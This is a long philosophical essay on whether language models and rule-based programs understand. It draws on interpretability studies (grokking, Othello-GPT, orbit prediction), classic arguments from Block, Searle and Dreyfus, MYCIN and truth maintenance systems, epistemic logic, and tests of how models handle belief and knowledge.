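Sound circuitry can be spread across several parts of a model. A model may work out 36 + 59 by combining a rough estimate of 92 with a separate calculation that the last digit is 5. Neither is enough alone, so finding only the rough estimate wouldn't show that the model can't really add. Likewise, if one good circuit is inactive in some case, the model may still understand that case through a different circuit.

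### What one good performance tells us

If a colleague explains clearly how to keep a company's accounts, we expect she can also keep them, find a mistake in someone else's, and say what would change if a customer paid late. Queloz and Beckmann think this inference is mostly safe when we make it about people. Our brains also do many things at once, but the principles a person cites when explaining a task usually guide how she does it. Where our knowledge is fragmentary, we use pen and paper, and the demands of other people, to connect the pieces.

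In a model, separate circuitry may support explaining a rule, following it and spotting mistakes. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme. Asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Prince Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. Queloz and Beckmann think this label goes too far, because the model could still explain the rule and spot the error. The experiment can't show whether the model lacked the circuitry for writing the rhyme or had it but other circuitry overrode it.

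An excellent essay on justification isn't very strong evidence that its writer weighs evidence well, since even an epistemology professor may believe gossip. It is weaker evidence when the writer is a model. On Queloz and Beckmann's account, this is true even if sound circuitry produced the essay.

Their proposal is hard to apply because nobody can fully reverse-engineer the largest models. They answer that partial evidence, including behaviour, still counts. The doctor could tell the model that her patient eats plenty of oranges and see whether it becomes less confident about scurvy. This is sensible, but it leaves her relying mostly on behaviour, which Queloz and Beckmann regard as inconclusive.

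### Cappelen and Dever's stronger claim

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much bolder view, that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", though they leave consciousness aside. They start from the observation that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. Their second premise is that mental capacities are connected, so that having some implies having others. Anything that understands English questions knows what English words mean, and anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it and therefore has beliefs. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions, which involve goals. They conclude that if we accept the observation, we should also accept that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

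Cappelen and Dever think we should ignore Searle's room and Bender and Koller's octopus, because a few theorists' reactions to odd stories are weak evidence compared with billions of real conversations. They also object to the octopus argument itself. Bender and Koller stress that the octopus couldn't recognise a coconut. But people can talk about the logician Kurt Gödel even if everything they believe about him is false, because their use of his name is connected to him through other speakers. Cappelen and Dever suggest that training on human writing could connect a model's words to the world in a similar way.

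This reply works well against the demand that a speaker be able to recognise whatever it talks about. The appeal to billions of conversations is weaker, because if a system produced the right words without understanding them, its users would have the same conversations and probably form the same opinion. Cappelen and Dever deny that talk of ChatGPT's understanding is loose or pretended, like talk of what a thermostat "tries" to do, but a sceptic can grant that people mean it literally and still think they are wrong. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) objects instead that Cappelen and Dever don't explore what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be.

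Cappelen and Dever agree with Queloz and Beckmann that models can understand, but for almost opposite reasons. Cappelen and Dever hold that finding the right structure inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a thought. It isn't necessary because a speaker might follow the rules of grammar using rough mental shortcuts, as long as other people corrected her mistakes. It isn't sufficient because a structure alone doesn't determine what a thought is about. If a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, you wouldn't be thinking about Argentina. The polyphonic account, in turn, casts doubt on Cappelen and Dever's second premise by denying that abilities which go together in people must also go together in models.

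### An answer to the sceptic, or a new meaning?

Queloz and Beckmann openly set out to change the concept of understanding. They want to keep the connections that guide trust, drop those that fit only human minds, and add new ones that suit networks. A sceptic may object that the revised concept is no longer a concept of understanding.

Whether evidence of internal organisation answers a sceptic about machine understanding depends on what the sceptic denies. Some say that models only match surface wording, or that they follow correlations and never causes. These are claims about what is inside a model, and finding sound circuitry would refute them without any change in the meaning of "understanding". It would not refute Searle's objection, because the man in his Chinese room could add hours by turning symbols into angles and still have no idea that the symbols stood for hours.

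He has a point about reference. The procedure that adds hours on a clock also adds months in a year and semitones in a musical scale, since each repeats after twelve steps, so its structure alone can't determine which of these it is about. Queloz and Beckmann require circuitry to correspond to its subject non-accidentally, with independent grounds for interpreting it that way. Their definition therefore assumes that something determines the subject, but doesn't specify what. The history of the words in the training text might determine it, as Cappelen and Dever suggest, though that wouldn't satisfy Searle, who ties meaning to consciousness.

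*Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) illustrates this last disagreement with an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but isn't conscious. People who think the being understands should look for harder tests to give machines, but no such test will satisfy those who think it doesn't, because they are treating consciousness as a requirement. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that it says models lack.

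Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter for every subject, because we mean different things by "understanding". A teacher who wonders whether a pupil understands fractions wants to know whether he can see how they relate to division, which is close to the internal view. The mother who talked to her daughter about love had experience in mind, so the internal view changes the meaning of the word in her case.

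Understanding epistemology seems closer to understanding fractions. To understand why Ana doesn't know the time, one has to see how knowledge, truth and luck are related. A sceptic who insists that nobody really grasps doubt without having felt unsure would have to explain why that feeling is needed to see what is wrong with relying on a stopped clock.

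## Whether a trained network is more than an input–output table

If understanding depends on internal organisation, a system that only looks up stored answers doesn't understand its subject, however good the answers are. LOOK-UP, with its table of recorded falls, was a small system of this kind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines one big enough to hold a conversation.

### Block's machine

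A team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which one of them always responds sensibly. To keep the responses consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. After the person's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with the three lines so far, and so on.

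The machine would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. The man plays brilliant games without needing any talent for chess. Block concludes that a capacity to respond sensibly to anything isn't enough for intelligence, because how a system produces its responses also matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this. If that is right, the example doesn't prove that internal processes matter.

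### Too many inputs for a table

Sceptics sometimes treat language models as real-life approximations of Block's machine. A little arithmetic shows that no model could be the machine itself. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and consider only inputs that are exactly 100 tokens long, about the length of a short paragraph. The number of possible inputs is

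50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470.

Even if a network with ten trillion (10^13) parameters could store a complete answer in each one, it would have answers for only one in 10^457 possible inputs.

Nearly all of these inputs are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are far too many to list. Block assumes there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, a figure he admits is arbitrary. An hour's conversation takes perhaps 100 sentences, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. This doesn't affect Block's argument, because his machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence. But a real network has to fit inside a computer, so if it copes with inputs that nobody has written before, it must be working out its answers instead of retrieving them.

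Working out an answer can take very little computation, though. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If you type "My father is afraid of everybody", it picks out "father", which ranks above "everybody", and outputs a question about what else comes to mind when you think of your father. If it finds no key word, it gives a stock reply. The program can respond to all 10^470 inputs without understanding anything about fathers. Block suggests that a fairly small table combined with many such tricks might converse as well as most people do. So although a network can't be a complete table, given the arithmetic, it could still be a large collection of shallow tricks. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it has anything better.

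### From memorising to calculating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the entire procedure used by a small network they had trained to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is one full turn of 113 plus 17, so the answer is 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network trained repeatedly on the same 30% of them, and the researchers kept the rest for testing.

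Within about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised the training sums, but it did badly on other sums, as a table would. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

By then the network was using angles. In the simplest version of its method, each step around the clock is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. This puts 50 at 159.3 degrees and 80 at 254.9 degrees. Together they make 414.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the angle for 17. The network doesn't add the angles directly. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines these using a formula from school trigonometry:

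cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

For 50 and 80, this gives (−0.935)(−0.261) − (0.354)(−0.965) = 0.586, the cosine of the angle for 17. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by turning the combined angle back by that many steps and taking the cosine of the remaining angle. Turning back 17 steps leaves an angle of zero, whose cosine is 1, the highest possible score.

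A single circle of this kind would be imprecise, because turning back 18 steps leaves only 3.19 degrees and so scores 0.998. The network gets around this by using five circles at once, on which each step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. The correct answer, 17, scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5. The wrong answer 18 scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2. (The real network gives some circles more weight than others, but the principle is the same.)

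Nanda and his co-authors tested this explanation by deleting parts of the calculation. Deleting any one of the five circles made the network's predictions much worse, while deleting everything else made them slightly better. They also found that the leap was less sudden than it looked, because the trigonometric procedure took shape between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the memorised answers were still there. Training penalised large weights, and this penalty gradually removed the memorised answers, which need more weight than the procedure does. Without the penalty or something similar, the networks never made the leap.

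So the same network, trained on the same sums, was close to being a table at one point but not later. A test that used only the training sums couldn't have shown the difference. Unlike the puns of Block's machine, the network's later answers didn't repeat anyone else's work, since nobody had given it the answers to the other 70% of the sums.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same delayed leap and trigonometry in a diffusion model (a kind of network that generates images) that did its sums with pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to use quite different mechanisms for the same sums.

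Multiplication seemed messier until recently. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a network can turn it into addition. For example, when divided by 7, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves a remainder of 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, the same as 2 × 6 = 12. The network's calculations had looked messy because researchers had analysed them with mathematics suited to adding the original numbers rather than their exponents. So failing to find a neat structure inside a network is fairly weak evidence that there isn't one.

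### Tracking a board from a list of moves

Something similar happened with Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of their opponent's discs they trap between two of their own. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". Its training included no boards or rules, yet it learned to output legal moves. Beckmann and Queloz point out that it could do this even in games that began with an opening the researchers had kept out of its training, and that a quarter of all possible games begin this way. It therefore couldn't have been relying only on memorised games.

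Li and colleagues suspected that the model was keeping track of the board, so they trained separate small programs, called probes, to work out what was on each square from the model's internal activity. Simple probes did badly, but more complex ones had an error rate as low as 1.7%. This left some doubt, since a complex probe might be working out much of the board itself. Nanda and colleagues then found that simple probes work almost perfectly when they label pieces "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white".

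A successful probe shows that information about the board is present, but not that the model uses it. Both teams therefore changed the model's internal activity as though a disc had switched colour or disappeared. The model then output moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is strong evidence that it used an internal record of the board to choose moves. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found very similar records in larger and more recent models.

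Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts work well enough when few squares are left. Other researchers found that the model also contains many narrow rules, such as one that updates particular squares only when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are full. A model can apparently have a real grasp of where the discs are and still use many such rules.

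### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Researchers often say that Othello-GPT has a world model, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that this term is still surprisingly ambiguous. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use it to mean a model of how likely each action is to lead to each possible next state, which requires more than a record of the current state. They prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain such a model.

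The basic idea of the proof is that we can infer probabilities from an agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. Suppose we want to know how often a push opens a sticky door, and we have a robot that is very good at achieving goals. We let it choose between two goals, having the door open more than *r* times in 100 pushes or having it open at most *r* times. If the robot chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 69 but not when *r* is 70, its choices imply that a push works about 70% of the time.

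The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent can see the whole state and has at least two possible actions. For every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine the probability *P* of each change of state, with an error no greater than

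√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a push that works half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle goals with 51 steps, and at most about 0.033 if it can handle goals with 501. Longer plans therefore require a more accurate model.

An agent with only immediate goals doesn't need a world model in this sense. If its goal is to open the door right now, it should push whether pushing works 30% or 90% of the time, as long as nothing else works better, so its choices don't reveal the probability.

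The assumptions are strict, but the result seems fairly robust. In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a reasonably accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see their whole environment and to agents with a narrower range of abilities.

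However, the theorem doesn't help us distinguish a network from a table, because it applies to any agent that meets its conditions, however that agent works inside. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every possible history would reveal the same probabilities as the robot's choices did. It would therefore contain a world model too, though only implicitly, in the way that LOOK-UP's table contains the law of falling objects. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model or what the agent knows. It does show that nobody can build a very general agent without somehow giving it a lot of information about how its environment works. Someone would still have to show that a particular language model is general enough for the theorem to apply.

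### Good predictions without the law

The most striking evidence on the sceptical side comes from a network that predicts the orbits of planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted where planets would go next almost perfectly. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that used this law to predict orbits should need very little extra training to predict forces as well. But when they trained it on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly.

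The researchers then trained the network on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. None of them was Newton's, and three left out distance. I wouldn't read much into the formulas themselves, because such software will return some formula even if the predictions are inconsistent. But the same software did find Newton's law when the researchers applied it to a comparison model that had access to the planets' masses, velocities and positions, so the problem was with the network's predictions rather than the search.

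This doesn't mean the network was a table. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity, and an ellipse is a compact rule. A network could learn to continue ellipses without learning anything about forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, think the network's design was to blame. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. When training began, the network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than positions on opposite sides of the solar system. Even after training, its internal map of space was too imprecise to give reliable distances, without which it was unlikely to find Newton's law.

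Liu and colleagues gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With these two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, so that it could no longer continue a long curve, it developed internal representations of force.

This is good evidence that networks of this type can get beyond curve-fitting. But the researchers already knew that in Newtonian mechanics a planet's last two positions are enough to predict its next one. Someone studying an unknown law wouldn't know which restriction to impose. Together, the experiments suggest that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has found the underlying law, and that whether it does can depend on seemingly minor design choices.

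In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa describes another example besides orbits, a model that he and his colleagues trained on directions around Manhattan. Its directions were right 99% of the time, but when the researchers used them to reconstruct the model's map of the city, they found invented roads and routes that cut diagonally across the street grid.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello, with less encouraging results than the probes gave. They retrained each network on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that represents the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 after learning Othello and 0.71 without having learned it. Four other types of network did improve, but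 all remained well short of 1. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often made mistakes that left the legal moves unchanged, which means it had recovered just enough of the board to determine those moves, as its original training required.

These results are compatible with those of the earlier interventions. Changing the internal record showed that Othello-GPT used it to choose legal moves, whereas the retraining tested whether networks could apply what they had learned to other tasks. Networks that did better on this test were also easier to train on related tasks, such as judging which player had more discs.

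Mancoridis and colleagues found a similar failure, "Potemkin understanding", in the language model GPT-4o, which explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to follow it. As with the orbits, success at one task was a poor guide to success at another that seems to draw on the same knowledge. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the example doesn't show how often current models fail in this way.

### Several methods at once

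Networks may be uneven in this way partly because they often have several methods for the same task. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism roughly estimates the sum as 92, and another calculates that the last digit is 5. Beckmann and Queloz describe a third, which works out that the last two digits are 95. The model outputs 95 because that answer best fits all three.

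This is hard to classify as either a table or a calculation. A complete table of sums for pairs of numbers below 100 would need 10,000 entries. A table of last digits needs only 100, and children memorise something very similar before they learn to carry. A network could use a small table for one part of a problem and still calculate the answer as a whole. This seems closer to how people add than to Block's machine, though they don't usually make a separate rough estimate at the same time.

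A model that combines several methods, as the polyphonic conception describes, can also go wrong when one of those methods is correct. Beckmann and Queloz discuss experiments on syllogisms in which researchers found circuitry that handles logical structure correctly. Yet the model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were silly, for example that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions. Other circuitry, which responds to how plausible the sentences are, outweighed the logical circuitry.

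Language models do memorise some things. *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out that they sometimes reproduce parts of their training text word for word, even though training doesn't give them a table of ready-made completions. In a 2025 study that Beckmann and Queloz also discuss, Merullo and colleagues tried to separate memorised material from more general abilities by removing the parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage it was given.

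So a correct answer could come from something like a table or from something much more general, even within the same model. This makes it harder to test whether a model understands what knowledge is. Philosophers have written about stopped clocks for decades, so a model that answers that Ana doesn't know the time may only be repeating their conclusion. An unfamiliar story about a belief that is true by luck would be a better test.

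## How rule-based programs handle belief and evidence

Anyone can read the method a rule-based program uses to reach an answer, because people wrote it down, whereas finding out how a trained network reached an answer takes careful experiments. Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs that weigh evidence, give up beliefs that have lost their support, and work out who knows what. A good deal of epistemology can therefore be written as explicit rules, though it is less clear that a program that follows those rules understands any of it.

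### Weighing evidence with numbers

The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules seldom claimed certainty. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they said that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. The programmers therefore gave most rules a certainty factor, which Shortliffe describes in *Details of the Consultation System* as a number from −1 to +1. A negative number counts against the conclusion.

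MYCIN's rule about bacteroides has a factor of 0.6. Suppose another rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5. MYCIN combined two supporting factors *X* and *Y* with the formula

*X* + *Y*(1 − *X*),

which gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The bacteroides rule leaves a gap of 0.4 between the current belief and certainty, and the other rule closes half of it. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never goes above 1. An uncertain premise weakens a rule. If MYCIN is only 0.5 sure that the organism is rod-shaped, the bacteroides rule contributes 0.3 instead of 0.6.

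The formula can give too much weight to weak evidence. Ten rules with a factor of 0.2 each combine to give 0.89, even if several of them rest on nearly the same fact about the patient. MYCIN also handled conflicting evidence badly at first, because it subtracted the total against a conclusion from the total in favour. Eight or nine good rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just under the 0.2 that many rules required to treat something as true. Van Melle's revised formula divides the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two numbers, which gives 0.199/0.2, or about 0.99.

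It was never very clear what MYCIN's certainty factors meant. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) shows that their original definition, in terms of probability, contradicts the formulas for combining them. The factors also mixed the strength of the evidence for an infection with the danger of missing it. The programmers raised the factors for Pseudomonas, a bacterium that often kills burn patients, so that MYCIN would consider it when choosing a treatment. The danger of an infection can justify treating it as a precaution, but it is not evidence that the patient has it. When the philosopher Patrick Suppes asked whether the numbers modelled how doctors think or how they ought to think, MYCIN's designers said neither. They wanted a program that made good decisions, and to a large extent they got one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts its diagnostic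 skill close to that of human experts, though only in its own narrow field.

MYCIN could also explain its questions and conclusions. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types "WHY", MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists what it has already established, and prints the rule that uses the answer. If the doctor types "WHY" again, it replies that the category is needed to identify the organism. The doctor can also ask how MYCIN established a fact. For the laboratory stain result, it replies "You said so", meaning that the doctor entered it.

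### Beliefs that depend on their reasons

MYCIN's rules were for reaching conclusions. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a system for giving them up, called a truth maintenance system. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, describes it as one part of a larger reasoning program. It stores each belief with the reasons for it, and a reason can require that the program hold some beliefs and lack others. Here is how it might store Ana's beliefs about the time:

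| Belief | Reason for holding it |
|---|---|
| A. The clock shows three. | Premise |
| B. The clock is working. | Assumed unless the program believes E |
| C. It is three o'clock. | A and B |
| D. The bank is open. | C |
| E. The clock has stopped. | None |

At first the program believes A, B, C and D. When someone tells it that the clock has stopped, it adds E as a premise. B loses its only reason, so the program drops it, and then drops C and D for the same reason. It really is three o'clock, but the program is right to drop that belief, because nothing supports it any longer. If the program had also recorded that customers were walking out of the bank, it would have kept D. If Ana had instead misread the clock, withdrawing A would have removed C and D in the same way. The reasons can't be circular, so the program can't believe both that the bank is open because it is three and that it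 is three because the bank is open.

Despite its name, the system doesn't check whether its beliefs are consistent. Its beliefs could include both that it is three o'clock and that it is nine o'clock until the larger program marked the pair as a contradiction. Another procedure would then trace the contradiction to its underlying assumptions and retract one. Because this procedure never retracts premises, it would retract the assumption that the clock was right and keep the premise that Ana saw it correctly.

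Philosophers call this a foundations theory of belief, since every belief must rest on reasons that go back to some starting point. Under a coherence theory, beliefs don't need such reasons. People can keep any belief that fits with their other beliefs, and should change as little as possible when they learn something new. Gilbert Harman and Peter Gärdenfors, who both prefer coherence, point out that people seldom remember their reasons. Most of us couldn't say where we learned that Paris is the capital of France, and it would be odd to stop believing it for that reason.

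But a coherence theory needs something to take the place of the reasons. Suppose Ana trusts both her watch and the clock, and finds they disagree. She has to stop trusting at least one, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Gärdenfors ranks beliefs by how much we would lose by giving them up. Doyle replies that if the ranking holds enough information to recover the reasons, keeping it up to date takes at least as many resources as storing the reasons would. Under either theory, the program must start with either reasons or a ranking.

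### The logic of knowledge

Epistemic logic is a set of formal rules for reasoning about what people know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives two of its best-known principles. If *Kp* means that someone knows *p*, they are

*Kp* → *p* (whatever she knows is true)

*Kp* → *KKp* (if she knows something, she knows that she knows it)

Almost everyone accepts that knowledge requires truth, but the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it is disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* connects this dispute with a wider debate about whether knowledge depends only on things the knower can find out by reflection. For example, a child who reads a reliable clock seems to know the time, but if she has never wondered whether the clock is reliable, it is much less obvious that she knows that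 she knows it.

The usual way to interpret these formulas is to list possible worlds, meaning ways things might be. Someone knows *p* if *p* is true in every world that her information leaves open. If the list for Ana includes only worlds in which it is three o'clock, the logic implies that she knows the time. Adding a world in which the clock stopped at three and it is now four makes the logic imply that she doesn't. The second list is the right one, but whoever makes the list has to recognize that, which takes most of the understanding the example calls for.

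Rules work very well when a puzzle fixes the list of possible worlds. Suppose a father tells two children, Ben and Mia, that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. Each can see only the other's forehead, and only Mia is muddy. There are four possible worlds, and the father's remark rules out the one in which both children are clean. Mia sees that Ben is clean, so she knows she is muddy and says so. Ben can then work out that he is clean, because if he were muddy too, Mia would still be unsure.

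In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) present a program that solves such puzzles by crossing out worlds. With ten players it considers up to 1,024 worlds, and its method guarantees the right answer. They used it to mark the answers of nine language models, including GPT-5. Most of the models they analysed did well when every player could see all the others, even in stories invented for the test, but did much worse when each player could see only a random selection of the others.

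The puzzle works only if the children reason perfectly. If Mia is distracted and says that she doesn't know, Ben will wrongly conclude that he is muddy. This is a case of the problem philosophers call logical omniscience. If *p* is true in every world that someone's information leaves open, then so is everything that follows logically from *p*. The modelled person therefore knows all the logical consequences of what she knows, and the same goes for belief. Anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem that follows from them, including those that took mathematicians centuries to prove.

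A textbook chapter also called *Epistemic Logic* describes one solution, which is to treat the logic as being about an ideal reasoner, or about what is implicit in a person's knowledge. That is reasonable, but the logic then no longer describes what people actually know. Jaakko Hintikka, who founded the field, tried two other solutions, and Jago (2006) argues in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that both fail. Doyle's system has the opposite fault. It can believe that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, without believing that the match is off, unless someone has given it a reason that links them.

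### Is any of this understanding?

If understanding is a kind of internal organisation, Doyle's system has a fairly good claim to it. It contains an accurate, readable record of which beliefs depend on which, and this record controls what it believes. It also does well on Woodward's what-if test, since anyone can add the premise that the clock has stopped and see which beliefs change. Similarly, when a user asks "WHY", MYCIN prints the rule it is using.

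The obvious objection to saying that such a program understands its beliefs is Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Doyle accepts that the system handles a stored belief the same way whatever the belief is about. The program would run exactly as before if we replaced "The clock has stopped" with "The cat is asleep" throughout, which is a very good reason to deny that it understands clocks.

It is a weaker reason to deny that the program understands justification, because a belief depends on its reasons in the same way whatever its subject. A better reason is that the program in the example has no symbol for justification. It manages its own beliefs, but it can't represent whether *Ana* is justified in hers. The program that solves the forehead puzzles can work out what other people know, but it doesn't manage any beliefs of its own. Each program has part of what we would expect from someone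 who understood epistemology, but neither could use its part for the other's task.

Another objection is that these programs can't question their rules. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a MYCIN rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN contains only the rule, not this explanation. A doctor who knows the explanation can break the rule when the infection might kill the child. In Wei's terms, MYCIN has a reason for its advice but no explanation of why it is a reason. Clancey once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) he says that a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

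Clancey found that doctors, too, often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct. Programmers can write down some of the missing explanations. One program explained MYCIN's rules about bacterial meningitis by relating them to the steps of an infection, such as how the bacteria get into the body. But each explanation rests on others, in this case down to chemistry, and the programmers have to stop somewhere.

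The objection applies to MYCIN but not to all rule-based programs. Doyle notes that a system can treat its reasons as beliefs, which then need reasons of their own. Eurisko, a later discovery program, could rewrite some of its own rules. A version of MYCIN built on Doyle's plan could drop the tetracycline rule when a child's life was at risk, if someone had told it that this was a good reason to do so.

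### Dreyfus on relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that rules had a deeper problem than missing explanations. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, traces rule-based AI back to an old philosophical assumption that understanding a subject means having a theory of it, built from facts that mean the same in every context. The brothers object that this leaves out the background of common sense that people rely on in everyday life and neglects how much of human expertise consists in recognising patterns.

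MYCIN's rule linking alcoholism to two of the bacteria that cause meningitis applies only to patients over 17, because the programmers assumed that younger patients aren't alcoholics. A doctor who smelled alcohol on a 16-year-old boy would see that the assumption was wrong for that patient. Clancey also describes cases of meningitis caused by Coccidioides, an organism found in California's San Joaquin Valley, among people in the San Francisco Bay Area who hadn't been to the valley. Freak winds had carried the organism there, and no list of questions for meningitis patients would have included the weather.

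If we added a rule about wind, we would need another rule for when to consider it, since wind is hardly ever relevant to meningitis, and that rule would have exceptions too. Dreyfus concluded that skilled people have dealt with so many cases that they simply see what is relevant, without following rules to work it out.

This argument explains why nobody ever finished writing the rules down. It doesn't prove that no program could judge relevance, because a computer's basic operations just run, without a further rule for applying each rule. Learning-based systems avoid the need to list in advance what might matter, and Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network in the 1950s, favoured learning for roughly this reason. A current language model that was told about the boy's drinking or the winds would probably take them into account. Dreyfus was right about rules that experts dictate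 and programmers type in, but if he meant formal rules of every kind, his claim was too strong, because a language model also works by multiplying and adding numbers according to fixed rules.

Learning from examples doesn't remove all of Dreyfus's worries. He also thought that things matter to us because we have bodies and needs, and a network trained on descriptions of pain still has neither. Without written rules, a system's explanations may also be less reliable. A language model's explanation for advising against tetracycline may well include the drug's effect on the child's teeth, which MYCIN's could not. But MYCIN's explanation came from a record of the rules it had used, whereas the language model's may have little to do with what produced its advice.

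## Whether language models grasp what knowledge and belief are

Any leading language model can describe the main theories of knowledge, which is weak evidence that it understands them. Applying the concepts to people and governing one's own beliefs are harder, and researchers have tested models on both. The results are ambiguous, because a model may fail a test despite having the concept if it answers a different question, and it may pass by only recalling a rule about the concept.

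### Acknowledging a false belief

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a test of whether models distinguish what people believe from what is true. In one task, the model is given "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and must answer "yes", "no" or "undeterminable". The right answer is always yes, even if X is false, because the question is about what the speaker believes.

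A study published in 2025 tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the right answer for 98.2% of true beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), GPT-4o and later models were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. Yet the newer models correctly judged whether a statement was true about 91% of the time.

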